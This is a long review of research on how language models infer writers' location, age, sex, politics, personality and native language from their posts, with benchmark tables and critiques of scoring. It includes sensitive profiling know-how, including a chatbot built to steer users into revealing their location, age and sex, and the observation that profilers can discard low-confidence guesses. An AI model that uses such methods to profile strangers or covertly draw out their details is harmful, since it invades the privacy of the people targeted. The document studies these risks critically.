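GPT-4 went through all 520 profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. The human readers took 112 hours, which would have cost about $2,240 at $20 an hour. The paper rounds GPT-4's advantage to 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper.

The speed figure depends on running eight copies of the prompt at once. A single copy would have needed about 220 minutes, making it roughly 30 times as fast as a person. The human readers also had more to do, because they were searching the web and rating every label. Staab and colleagues consider the comparison fair because anyone profiling strangers in bulk would run many copies at once, which seems reasonable. The cost matters more than the speed, because at about four cents a profile, nobody has to choose which strangers are worth profiling.

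The result matters even without confirmation from the writers. GPT-4 may do no better than an attentive person with fifteen minutes to spare, but most people have been protected by the fact that no such person would spend that time on them.

The paper also tests a chatbot that steers a conversation so that the user gives away their location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal these things. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59% of the time overall and 68% of the time for sex. The result for sex is weak, since random guessing would get 50%. Because GPT-4 also played the users, the test is only indirect evidence about people.

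### Text with the names and places removed

One defence is to remove the revealing words. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through Microsoft's Azure Language Service, which replaced names, places, organizations, dates, ages and other numbers with asterisks, along with words such as "husband". They set it to remove even uncertain matches. GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%, even though the tool was supposed to have removed every place name. Such a tool would probably leave in a phrase like "hook turn", which can hint at a location but is not a place name.

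The paper reports the results by hardness only as percentages, but its tables give the number of labels for each attribute at each level of hardness and certainty. Adding up the relevant cells gives the counts. These counts cover the five attributes that the tool could handle: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

| Hardness | Labels | Right on original text | Right on masked text | Fall in points |
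|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | 159 (85.0%) | 82 (43.9%) | 41.2 |
| 2 | 174 | 136 (78.2%) | 103 (59.2%) | 19.0 |
| 3 | 95 | 74 (77.9%) | 61 (64.2%) | 13.7 |
| 4 | 38 | 32 (84.2%) | 20 (52.6%) | 31.6 |
| 5 | 13 | 9 (69.2%) | 8 (61.5%) | 7.7 |
| All | 507 | 410 (80.9%) | 274 (54.0%) | 26.8 |

The researchers conclude that masking helps less and less as the cues get subtler. The first three levels, each with a decent number of labels, support this. Level 4 runs against the trend, which they attribute to labels that often depend on looking up a name, such as that of a local event, that the tool would have removed. At level 5, the fall from 69.2% to 61.5% comes from a single label. With only 13 labels, the true accuracy on masked text could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 82%, so this level provides almost no evidence either way.

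The overall result is much better supported. GPT-4 kept about two-thirds of its correct answers after masking. Some of those could be lucky, since a model can guess a typical Reddit user's income or age without reading the posts, but luck is a poor explanation for naming the right city.

### Inventing the people instead

Staab and colleagues did not release PersonalReddit because its comments are by real people. It was still unavailable in October 2026, according to *SPARC* (2026), which extends this kind of research to transcribed speech. Outsiders therefore cannot check the labels or test newer models on the dataset. The researchers did release 525 artificial examples, each a reply to a question. GPT-4's accuracy on these was 73.7% overall and fell from 94.7% at level 1 to 64.7% at level 5, a much steeper decline than on Reddit.

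Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, simulated a whole forum to create a dataset called SynthPAI. GPT-4 generated 300 fictional profiles, each covering the same eight attributes and a matching writing style. An LLM agent then played each person. The agents chose discussions that fit their profiles' interests and took turns replying to one another. Their instructions were to let their profiles show without stating them. The resulting dataset has 103 threads and 7,823 comments. GPT-4 labeled which attributes a reader could infer from each comment, and a human reviewer corrected the labels.

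Anyone can use the data without exposing a real person. The correct answers don't depend on a reader's judgment, because the profiles existed before the comments did, so the human readers can be checked too, which is rarely possible. Their labels matched the profiles 83% of the time, so about one in six was wrong, even though the setting was designed to produce usable cues.

The dataset then loses most of this advantage because the researchers kept only the 1,110 labels where the human guess matched the profile. The test therefore excludes cases where the text misled the reviewer, although real posts must include many of them. *Beyond PII*, which used SynthPAI to test people's awareness of these inferences, describes the dataset as containing attributes that LLMs can reliably infer. It is therefore suitable for comparing models or defences, but not for estimating how often a model would be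 right about a random person.

Individually, the artificial comments are hard to tell from real ones. When 40 people looked at 500 artificial and 500 real comments, they identified 51.9% correctly and judged 81% to be human. But a comment can sound human and still be unusually informative. In one thread about sexism at work, nearly every character mentions their line of work, from retail and newsrooms to kitchens and public health. There is also a risk of circularity, because GPT-4 may easily recognize a nurse from Toronto if the character matches how GPT-4 portrays one.

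GPT-4 scored 76% on SynthPAI, the best of 18 models and about ten points below its score on Reddit. The models ranked in much the same order as before, and GPT-4 again inferred about half of the locations correctly after masking. Yukhymenko and colleagues suggest that SynthPAI is harder because real people sometimes state their age or location outright, which the agents were instructed not to do. Their own hardness ratings give little support to this explanation, since they put 338 of the 1,110 labels (30%) at level 1, a slightly larger share than in PersonalReddit. More than half of the occupation labels are at level 1.

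### Scores since 2025

SynthPAI has become the usual test for newer models and methods. Its scores vary widely, even for the same model.

| Source | Model | Method | Accuracy on SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yukhymenko and colleagues | GPT-4 | One prompt | 76% |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-4o | One prompt | 70.6% |
| Yan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | One prompt | 67.5% |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-4 | One prompt | 77.9% |
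| Du and colleagues | GPT-5 | One prompt | 80.3% |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-4 | Several agents | 87.0% |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-5 | Several agents | 89.7% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4o | One prompt | 88.7% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Several agents | 88.3% |

The four figures from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) are plain averages of its results for the eight attributes. Its method splits the work among four LLM agents: one plans, one fetches posts ten at a time, one extracts attributes, and one resolves contradictions. In its results, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 adds only two or three points, while replacing the single prompt with agents adds nine.

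The second of these gains may not be real. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with GPT-4o and found no advantage for the agents. It scored every method by the same generous rule, which can accept the right region without the city, or an age range that contains the true age. Under this rule, the single prompt scored 88.7%. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used much the same prompt with the same model and reported 70.6%. The two papers did not use identical sets of labels, but the 18-point gap for one model is far larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a score on this benchmark means little without the scoring rule.

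On the 525 older examples, Yan and colleagues got 71.2% from GPT-4o and 68.4% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, no better than the original GPT-4. In *Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* (2025), eight models averaged 74.9% on SynthPAI, and the best reached 83.7%. Masking with Microsoft's tool lowered the average by only about five points. These results do not seem to show the rapid progress that LLMs have made elsewhere. Perhaps the text does not settle the remaining labels, or the graders reject reasonable answers. GPT-5, the newest model in the table, is no longer among the leading models, so these scores are at best a lower bound on what current models can do.

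There is less evidence from real posts. Yan and colleagues collected and labelled a new set of Reddit comments using the method that produced PersonalReddit. GPT-4o scored 78.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.9%. Every percentage they report for this set matches a whole number of correct answers out of 70, so the set probably has 70 labels, and the gap between the two models would be four answers.

Du and colleagues tested their agents on 250 very active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each. GPT-4 produced about 86 attributes per person, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000. They accepted every attribute that GPT-4 had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, which was 98% of the total. This check is weaker than the one in the original Reddit study, because the readers judged GPT-4's answers instead of finding their own. The researchers acknowledge that they had no ground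 truth for these users.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports that LLMs were faster and more accurate than people at guessing personal attributes from profiles that combined text with images. People competed against the models in this test instead of supplying the correct answers, as they did for PersonalReddit, so the results could show models outperforming them. However, the profiles were artificial, and two other LLMs graded the models' guesses.

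## Language models tested against writers' own reports

A model's guess can match a careful reader's and still be wrong, so checking it requires asking the writer. Several research teams have done this since 2023, mostly by collecting text from people who had also filled in a survey or questionnaire. The models did worse in these tests than GPT-4 did on PersonalReddit, and much worse for some attributes. Even the studies from autumn 2026 used models released in 2025 or earlier, so the newest models may do better.

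### Single tweets and whole accounts

One of the newest tests is a side experiment in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026). It used 10,000 tweets by 1,000 YouGov survey panelists, who had reported nine attributes, including age, race, income and ideology. The researchers showed LLMs one tweet at a time and asked about its author. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused at least three-quarters of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered.

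Claude identified race correctly for 79% of writers, but 79% of the panel is White, so guessing "White" every time would be about as accurate. It was right for 96% of White writers, but only 17% of Black writers, 22% of Hispanic writers and at most 3% of writers in any other group. Compared with the majority baseline, which always guesses the most common category, it did somewhat better on sex (69% against 54%) and slightly better on ideology (35% against 31%). On the other six attributes, including age, education and income, it did no better than the baseline.

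These tweets averaged 92 characters, so the test is weak evidence of what a model could do with a long posting history. Still, Sap and colleagues' lexicon did worse than its baseline when guessing sex from one message, whereas Claude scored 15 points above its own baseline.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only a Twitter username and let them look up the account. The 1,384 account holders had answered a survey in 2018.

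| Attribute | Possible answers | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 78% | 79% |
| Age | 4 | 72% | 90% |
| Social class | 3 | 88% | 65% |
| Politics | 3 | 59% | 42% |

The paper compares these figures with random guessing, which is too easy to beat. One of the four age bands runs from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey was 33. For class, the researchers merged "lower middle", "middle" and "upper middle" into one answer, so a program that always answered "middle class" might well match GPT-4o's 88%.

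The scores also depended heavily on the prompt. After a slight change, o3's accuracy on class fell from 65% to 18%, worse than picking at random. GPT-4o's accuracy on politics fell from 59% to 34% when the researchers supplied a link to the profile instead of the username. The account holders had not changed, so at least some of these guesses had little to do with them.

The result for sex is more convincing, since 55% of the people surveyed were women. But the models could also see names and profile pictures. In a separate experiment with invented accounts, Twitter suspended many of the accounts, which left only the name and picture visible, and the models' accuracy on sex was about the same. The study is therefore useful evidence about what a stranger can learn from a username, but not about what the posts reveal.

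### Guessing a party from other subjects

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested GPT-4o on 3,511 users of the debating website Debate.org who had listed themselves as Republicans or Democrats, in nearly equal numbers. The model read each user's arguments one debate at a time, guessed a party, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then used the most confident guesses about each user to assign that user a party.

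GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.685 using debates outside the site's "Politics" category, which corresponds to classifying roughly 69% of users correctly if the two groups are equal in size. Its score rose to 0.750 with political debates. Debates about religion were nearly as revealing, at 0.742, while those about sports, music and fashion revealed much less. Some of the "non-political" debates were about political issues, since users had filed arguments about abortion under Health and the minimum wage under Economics. The researchers report that accuracy stayed strong after they used trained classifiers to remove more of this material.

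On Reddit, the same method scored 0.799 outside politics. Reddit users don't list a party, so the researchers labelled people as Republicans if their comments were well received in r/Conservative and as Democrats if they were well received in r/democrats. The models did not see comments from either forum. People labelled this way are outspoken partisans, the kind of users who were also easier for Cohen and Ruths' classifiers to identify. The Reddit data were also more recent and contained about 23 texts per user, compared with about six on Debate.org. Any of these differences could account for the higher score, so it would be a mistake to quote 0.799 as the accuracy for people in general. The Debate.org users were not representative either, since they had chosen to debate strangers online and declare a party.

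The confidence ratings may matter more than the averages. GPT-4o did no better than a coin toss on the texts where it was least confident, but its F1 was above 0.8 where it was most confident. A company that profiles strangers can discard the model's low-confidence guesses.

A language model's stated confidence may not be a reliable guide to its accuracy for every attribute. Piastra and Catellani tested ChatGPT-4 on personality and found that its confidence was a poor guide (*Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, 2026).

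### Dating profiles

*Language Models Model Us* (2024), a research post on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-3.5 on essays that users of the dating site OkCupid had written in 2012. The users had also stated their sex, age, ethnicity, education and sexual orientation. Most experiments used 300 profiles, with about 300 words from each. The model chose from a short list of answers, such as "male" or "female", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each.

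| Attribute | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 50% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Education | 56% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (up to 30, or over) | 53% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

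GPT-3.5 did well on the first three attributes, though each accuracy figure could easily be off by four or five points because the sample was only 300 profiles. It did far worse on sexual orientation than a program that always answers "straight".

If 93% of writers are straight, the odds that a writer is straight are about 13 to 1 before considering the text. "Gay" or "bisexual" is then the better guess only if the text contains cues more than 13 times as common among gay or bisexual writers as among straight ones. Few essays about food and weekend plans contain cues that strong. GPT-3.5 seems to have guessed as if the options it was offered were about equally likely.

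Most of the people the model mislabels would be straight. Out of 1,000 writers, 70 would be gay or bisexual and the model would get 330 wrong, so at least 260 of the errors would be straight people labelled as something else. Even if the model flagged all 70 gay or bisexual writers, they would make up less than a fifth of the people it flagged. The earlier example of a trait that 2% of people have shows the same effect.

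However, the 93% figure probably doesn't fit this sample. It is close to the national survey figure that the post used for its baseline, but that baseline's Brier score of 0.29 is only possible if about 16% of the writers were gay or bisexual. Always answering "straight" would then have been right about 84% of the time, which is still much better than 67%. More than half of the people flagged would still be straight.

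### What the Brier score adds

Accuracy is the same whether a model's mistakes are hesitant or confident. The Brier score measures how far the model's stated probabilities were from the correct answers. Each possible answer has a value of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for one person is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the model's probabilities, and it ranges from 0 (certain and right) to 2 (certain and wrong). The overall score is the average over everyone.

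Suppose a model gives "female" 80% and "male" 20%. If the writer is a woman, the score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the writer is a man, it is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. A model that always gives each 50% scores 0.50 either way.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.53 for age. It put two-thirds of people in the right age group, but its probabilities were less useful than always giving 50%, because it assigned too high a probability to its wrong answers.

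Recalibration can fix this kind of overconfidence. The researchers compared the model's stated probabilities with how often the answers were right, and adjusted the probabilities to match. If a model assigns a group of people a 90% probability of being gay, but only 30% of them are, recalibration changes the 90% to 30%. Their method, isotonic regression, changes the probabilities without reversing the order in which the model ranks people.

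After recalibration, the Brier scores for sex, age and orientation improved a lot, while those for education and ethnicity stayed about the same. Accuracy hardly changed, rising only from 67% to 70% for orientation. That is hard to reconcile with the better Brier score, because a well-calibrated model that picks its most likely answer should be at least as accurate as always guessing the most common category.

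Recalibration also requires people whose true answers are known. A company with a large customer survey could do it, but someone who pastes a neighbour's posts into a chatbot can't, so the estimates they get remain overconfident.

### Two checks on the guesses about sex

To check whether the model relied on explicit disclosures, the researchers removed profiles containing words that indicate the writer's sex. Accuracy fell only from 90% to 88%, so the model did not depend on such disclosures to infer sex. (The 86% in the table comes from a later run.) The researchers did not repeat this check for the other attributes.

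GPT-3.5 might have seen the profiles in training, so the researchers also tested it on student essays too recent to be in its training data. It inferred the writer's sex with 80% accuracy, ten points lower than on the profiles. The drop may have nothing to do with memorization, because the essays were on set topics, whereas a dating profile is largely about its author. Either way, 80% is well above chance, even though the students had not chosen their own subjects.

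These results and other tests suggest that models infer a writer's sex more accurately when they have more text. Accuracy was 69% from one tweet and 86% from about 300 words, and GPT-4 reached 90% on the PAN data using 100 tweets per person.

### Personality

Researchers compare the models' personality ratings with questionnaires because no record lists traits such as agreeableness. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) studied 1,000 people from the same Facebook application that had supplied Schwartz and colleagues' volunteers. Each person had answered 100 questions about their personality. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated each person's Big Five traits from 1 to 5, using their latest 200 status updates in batches of 20.

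Across both models and all five traits, the ratings correlated with the questionnaires at 0.29 on average, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between people. If scores follow a normal curve, a person whom the model places above the median is above it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Models trained on labelled Facebook posts do a little better, averaging 0.37 in the study that Peters and Matz use for comparison. The LLMs came impressively close without training for the task, but neither correlation is high enough for judging one person.

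The models also made different errors for men and women. In the questionnaires, women scored much higher than men on neuroticism and slightly higher on agreeableness. Neither model's ratings showed the difference in neuroticism, and both models rated women higher on the other four traits. Their errors were larger for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, although GPT-4's were larger for women on extraversion. The correlations between ratings and questionnaire scores within each sex did not differ significantly. The models therefore ranked men against other men about as well as they ranked women against other women, but they often rated men as a group too high or too low. If an employer used these ratings to compare male and female applicants, some of the differences would come from the model's errors.

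The evidence on age is weaker. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness but smaller ones on agreeableness, and GPT-4 showed no such differences. "Older" here means above the median age in a sample whose average age was 24.

Newer models have not done better. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of Facebook activity by 1,214 Italians. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on transcripts of interviews with 518 American adults. The table shows how the models' personality estimates correlated with questionnaire scores.

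| Trait | GPT-4 (Peters and Matz) | GPT-4o and Gemini combined (Marengo and colleagues) | GPT-5 mini (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.33 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Extraversion | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Neuroticism | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.03 |

The Italian results average 0.17, which puts 56% of people on the correct side of the median if scores are normally distributed. The abstract gives higher figures, from 0.18 to 0.31, because Marengo and colleagues corrected for measurement error in their questionnaire. Short questionnaires are noisy, and theirs had only two questions per trait. The correction is a reasonable way to estimate how well the ratings would match a perfect questionnaire, but it doesn't make the guess about any particular person more accurate.

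The paper also reports that the models explain up to 72% of the variance in openness "relative to random guesses", whereas a correlation of 0.20 explains 4% of the variance. The random guesses were spread evenly over the 1-to-7 scale, so a program that rated everyone as average would probably also beat them easily.

The interviews are a different kind of text from posts, and several models have done poorly on them. In an earlier study, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested GPT-4.1 mini, Llama and DeepSeek on the same interviews and found no correlation above 0.25 for any trait.

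### More favourable results

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They had seven LLMs rate people's personalities from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' ratings agreed with self-reports at least as well as ratings by someone who knows the person usually do. Averaging the seven models' ratings worked best. The results may not carry over to social media, because people probably reveal more about themselves when they record their thoughts for a psychologist than when they post online.

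The human benchmark is also lower than it sounds. In Peters and Matz's data, friends rated 68 of the users, and their ratings correlated with the users' own at only 0.30 on average. GPT-4's ratings matched the users' own about as well, but 68 people is too few to be at all confident of this. Wright and colleagues did not compare the models directly with friends or family, as the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* points out, or test whether accuracy differed by age, sex or race.

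Training on labelled examples raises the scores, sometimes by a lot. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that LLMs without such training agreed least with self-reports and fine-tuned ones agreed most. When Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on four-fifths of their interviews and tested it on the rest, the correlation reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness but was slightly below zero for openness.

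There is good reason to doubt the correlation of 0.72, which is more than twice what friends achieve. The interviews came from five separate studies of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students, and other adults. Interviewers asked each group about its own experiences, so the group is obvious from a transcript. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, a model could score well by recognizing which group a person belonged to. Testing the model within each group would expose any such confound.

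Another of the team's results fits this explanation. A simpler method, which predicted scores from embeddings, did better on conscientiousness after training on 82 people (0.58) than on 414 (0.48). A method should need many examples to learn subtle signs of personality but only a few to recognize a firefighter. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest that the cause was a setting they had not tuned. They also warn that their results may not apply equally to any one population.

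### Why readers' labels give higher scores

Much of the gap arises because Staab and colleagues could score only the attributes that a reader had managed to infer, whereas a survey also includes people whose posts contain no useful cue.

Readers and models also tend to make the same mistakes. Someone who posts constantly about parties will look extraverted to both, even if they are shy and post to compensate. In a study by Marengo and colleagues, two models' ratings of extraversion correlated with each other at 0.83, but their combined ratings correlated with people's own answers at only 0.23. So asking a second model, or the same one ten times, gives little reassurance that a guess is true.

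Self-reports also contain errors. People may describe themselves too favorably in a questionnaire or understate their age on a dating site, and a model that infers the true answer is then marked wrong. For sex or education, such errors are probably too rare to change the results much. For personality, errors in the questionnaire explain part of the weak match between inferences and self-reports, but the correlations are modest even after correction.

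The table compares the attributes that appear in both kinds of test. The scoring rules differ, so only large gaps mean much.

| Attribute | GPT-4 against readers' labels | LLMs against writers' own reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% | 86% from dating profiles, 69% from one tweet |
| Education | 68% | 79% from dating profiles, no better than the baseline from one tweet |
| Age | 78%, within five years | 66% for two age groups, no better than the baseline from one tweet |
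| Relationship status | 92% | No better than the baseline from one tweet |
| Income | 63% | No better than the baseline from one tweet |

Language models infer sex well under both methods, and education reasonably well from a few hundred words. How well they infer age is less certain. The high score for relationship status comes only from readers' labels, and one tweet is too short to confirm or refute it. The same is true of income, which had only 40 such labels.

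None of these self-report studies tested location, which GPT-4 inferred from Reddit comments with 86% accuracy. Readers' labels are probably more trustworthy for location than for personality, because two readers can easily misjudge a stranger's temperament in the same way but are less likely to agree on the wrong city when a comment mentions a local detail such as hook turns.

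## Experiments that separate topic from author

Almost every guess described so far could have come from what people write about as easily as from how they write. An accuracy figure alone doesn't show which of the two the guess relied on, or how often it would fail if the writer switched to another topic.

Much of the research on this problem concerns native language, which affects both the mistakes people make in English and the places they mention. To separate these two kinds of cue, researchers mask words that reveal the topic, or test a classifier on forums that were not in its training data. They collect essays from people who were all assigned the same topics. They limit classifiers to features of style, such as function words ("the", "of"), which occur in texts on any subject. They also train neural networks not to rely on topic. Kumar and colleagues did all of these in one study.

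### Ten native languages on Reddit

Kumar and colleagues trained a neural network to identify a writer's native language from Reddit posts. They used about 260,000 posts of at least 50 words from forums about Europe, with equal numbers from native speakers of ten languages, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The network identified the correct language for 52.5% of new posts from the same forums, but only 25.7% of posts from unrelated forums.

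The researchers then listed the words most over-represented among each language's speakers. The Finnish list starts with "finland", "finnish" and "finns", and also includes "sauna" and "nokia". Most words on the ten lists name places, nationalities or politicians. Masking each language's top 20 words in the test posts cut accuracy on the familiar forums from 52.5% to 32.8%.

| Classifier | Forums about Europe | Other forums |
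|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary network, 20 words per language masked in the test posts | 32.8% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary network, 200 words per language masked in the test posts | 28.5% | 18.7% |
| Network trained and tested on posts with 20 words per language masked | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| Style features only | 21.2% | 18.5% |
| Topic-resistant network (described below) | 48.8% | 22.9% |

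Masking those words only in the test posts exaggerates how much the network relies on them, because it was never trained on posts with gaps. When the researchers masked the training posts too, accuracy was 38.7%, so the lack of such training accounts for about six of the twenty lost points.

Masking also misses many clues to the subject. A network trained without the top 20 words still did much better on forums about Europe than elsewhere, probably because hundreds of weaker words also indicate the subject. Another possible reason is that the researchers divided the posts at random, so some people may have had posts in both the training and the test set, and the network could have learned their favourite subjects.

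The style-only classifier used function words, sequences of parts of speech, and sentence length. On unfamiliar forums, it was right 18.5% of the time, nearly twice the rate of random guessing. These people's writing style therefore carries a real but weak signal.

Style is a much stronger signal of native language in essays by language learners than in the Reddit posts. Kumar and colleagues also tested essays on eight set topics by applicants to American universities, who between them spoke eleven native languages. When they held out one topic at a time for testing, the style-only classifier scored 50.9%, compared with 9% for random guessing. Many of the Reddit users write English almost like native speakers, so they make fewer revealing mistakes.

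### Training a network to ignore the topic

The topic-resistant network has three parts. An encoder, h, turns a text x into a list of numbers, h(x). A classifier, c, uses those numbers to predict the writer's native language, y. An adversary, a, uses the same numbers to predict the text's topic, t.

Here, t is a set of proportions, one for each language, calculated from the telling words. A post about saunas in Helsinki would have a high proportion for Finnish, whoever wrote it.

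Training alternates between two objectives:

1. Choose a to minimize the average of CE(a(h(x)), t).
2. Choose h and c to minimize the average of CE(c(h(x)), y) + CE(a(h(x)), U).

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when a network's probabilities match the target. U gives every topic the same probability. In the first step, the encoder stays fixed while the adversary learns to predict the topic. In the second, the adversary stays fixed while the encoder changes, so that the classifier can still predict the language but the adversary can do no better than assign every topic equal probability.

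Adversarial training didn't remove the topic at first. The encoder learned to store the topic in a form the current adversary couldn't detect, and the adversary recovered it after more training. Kumar and colleagues therefore kept every adversary they had trained and picked one at random at each step, which made the topic harder to hide.

The method raised accuracy from 58.3% to 60.4% on essays from unseen prompts and barely lowered it on essays from familiar prompts, from 62.0% to 61.9%. On unfamiliar Reddit forums, the topic-resistant network scored 22.9%, lower than the ordinary network's 25.7%. The paper's abstract says the model "generalizes better", which is true of the essays but not of the Reddit posts. When discussing the Reddit results, the researchers mainly compare the model with other methods of removing the topic, all of which did worse.

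One likely reason for the loss is that Finns sometimes mention Finland in forums about other things, so a network that ignores the word loses a useful cue. The method can also remove style by accident, because it treats any word that is typical of one group as topical. The German list includes "also", which has nothing to do with Germany. German speakers may use the word more in English because German has an identically spelled word meaning "so".

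The words the ordinary network weighted most heavily were all names of countries, peoples and languages, apart from "eu". For the topic-resistant network, they were almost all function words, such as "the", "in" and "to". This makes sense, since articles and prepositions are hard for people who learn English later in life. In one example, where a Swedish speaker discusses the history of Poland, the ordinary network predicted "Polish" and the topic-resistant one predicted "Swedish".

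But the topic-resistant network still used some topic information. With a second way of measuring which words mattered, "greece", "romania" and "finland" were back among the top words. Masking the 20 most telling words per language also lowered the network's score on familiar forums by ten points, about half the drop for the ordinary network.

The same approach may fail for other attributes. Dayanik and Padó (2021), in *Disentangling Document Topic and Author Gender in Multiple Languages*, report that adversarial training worked for topic but broke down for the author's gender, and that the results for gender differed between languages. They suggest that the features for topic and gender overlap. If a word is evidence of both, removing its information about one also removes information about the other.

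### More text and more languages

Goldin, Rabinovich and Wintner (2018), in *Native Language Identification with User Generated Content*, used 100-sentence samples instead of single posts, with each sample written by one Reddit user. There were 23 possible native languages, so random guessing would be right 4.35% of the time.

| Features | Forums about Europe | Other forums |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the list of forums a person uses | 69.0% | 36.2% |
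| Style only | 22.4% | 14.9% |

Accuracy falls in both rows, by many more points in the first. Even so, the full set of features was more than twice as accurate as style alone on unfamiliar forums. Part of that advantage may come from style, because the full set includes the 1,000 most common words and the 1,000 most common three-letter sequences, which reflect function words and spelling habits as well as topics.

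Some features, such as spelling errors, are hard to classify as style or content. German speakers wrote "bevore" and "devense", French speakers "governement", and Spanish speakers "negociate". Goldin and colleagues first counted spelling errors as style, but moved the whole category to content after finding that many of the "errors" were correctly spelled words in other languages.

Style is more useful for the easier task of telling native from non-native speakers. On unfamiliar forums, style features alone did this with 74.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Native speakers also had habits that helped identify them. They were more than three times as likely to write "try and" instead of "try to", and they left out possessive apostrophes more than twice as often.

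### Swapping the topics

When a classifier is less accurate on new topics, it may have relied on the old topics, or the new texts may just be harder. In *The Topic Confusion Task*, Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021) devised a test to distinguish these two causes. They used it to study how classifiers identify which journalist wrote an article, but the same design would work for age or sex.

One experiment used *Guardian* articles by twelve journalists, divided into two groups of six. The classifier might be trained only on politics articles from the first group and society articles from the second, then tested with the topics swapped. A classifier that has learned to associate politics with the first group will attribute articles to writers in the wrong group, whereas one that has learned style imperfectly will misattribute articles to writers in both groups.

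Each article has eleven possible wrong answers, six of them in the other group, so about 55% of errors should fall in that group if the topic had no influence. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, shows how far each method departs from that percentage.

| Method | Correct | Wrong, same group | Wrong, other group | Share of errors in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 79% |
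| Measures of style | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 57% |
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 59% |
| BERT, one model per writer | 51.6% | 8.2% | 40.2% | 83% |
| Best combination | 83.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 60% |

Classifiers that use word sequences are almost as accurate as those that use measures of style, but they fail for different reasons. Topic pulls the word-sequence classifiers towards the wrong group. The style classifiers' errors are spread almost as if topic had no effect, so they fail because their measures don't capture enough of each writer's style.

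BERT, a language model from 2018, did worst of the methods in the table. Much larger LLMs might do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more advanced model will rely more on style. The best combination masked rare words and added the other two kinds of style feature. An 83.3% success rate among twelve professional writers is good evidence that people have recognizable styles, at least in articles of about a thousand words.

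The reverse experiment keeps the subject and changes the wording. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), LLMs rewrote people's texts, in some cases only to correct the grammar, and classifiers then inferred the author's attributes from the rewritten versions. The classifiers labelled more of the authors as Democrats, even when they were Republicans, and more as men. The shift was large for politics and small for gender. Rewriting can also change content, but correcting grammar should not change the opinions expressed. If it didn't, the classifiers had been using more than the subject of the texts.

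### Is topic a shortcut or evidence?

Kumar and colleagues regard place names as easy clues with no linguistic significance, and think a classifier that uses them has learned the wrong thing. Their objection is reasonable both for studying how Finnish affects people's English and in criminal investigations, where a writer can mention Helsinki to mislead.

The counterargument is that topic is evidence like any other. For example, a post about the writer's childhood in Helsinki helps a reader infer where the writer comes from. In the odds formula, a cue's weight depends only on its likelihood ratio, whether or not the cue counts as style.

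The most striking support for this view comes from Goldin and colleagues, who recorded only whether each person had ever posted in each of 141 popular forums. From this information alone, they correctly identified the person's native language for 74.5% of samples from forums about Europe and 73.6% of samples from elsewhere. This was more accurate than using any feature they extracted from the writing itself.

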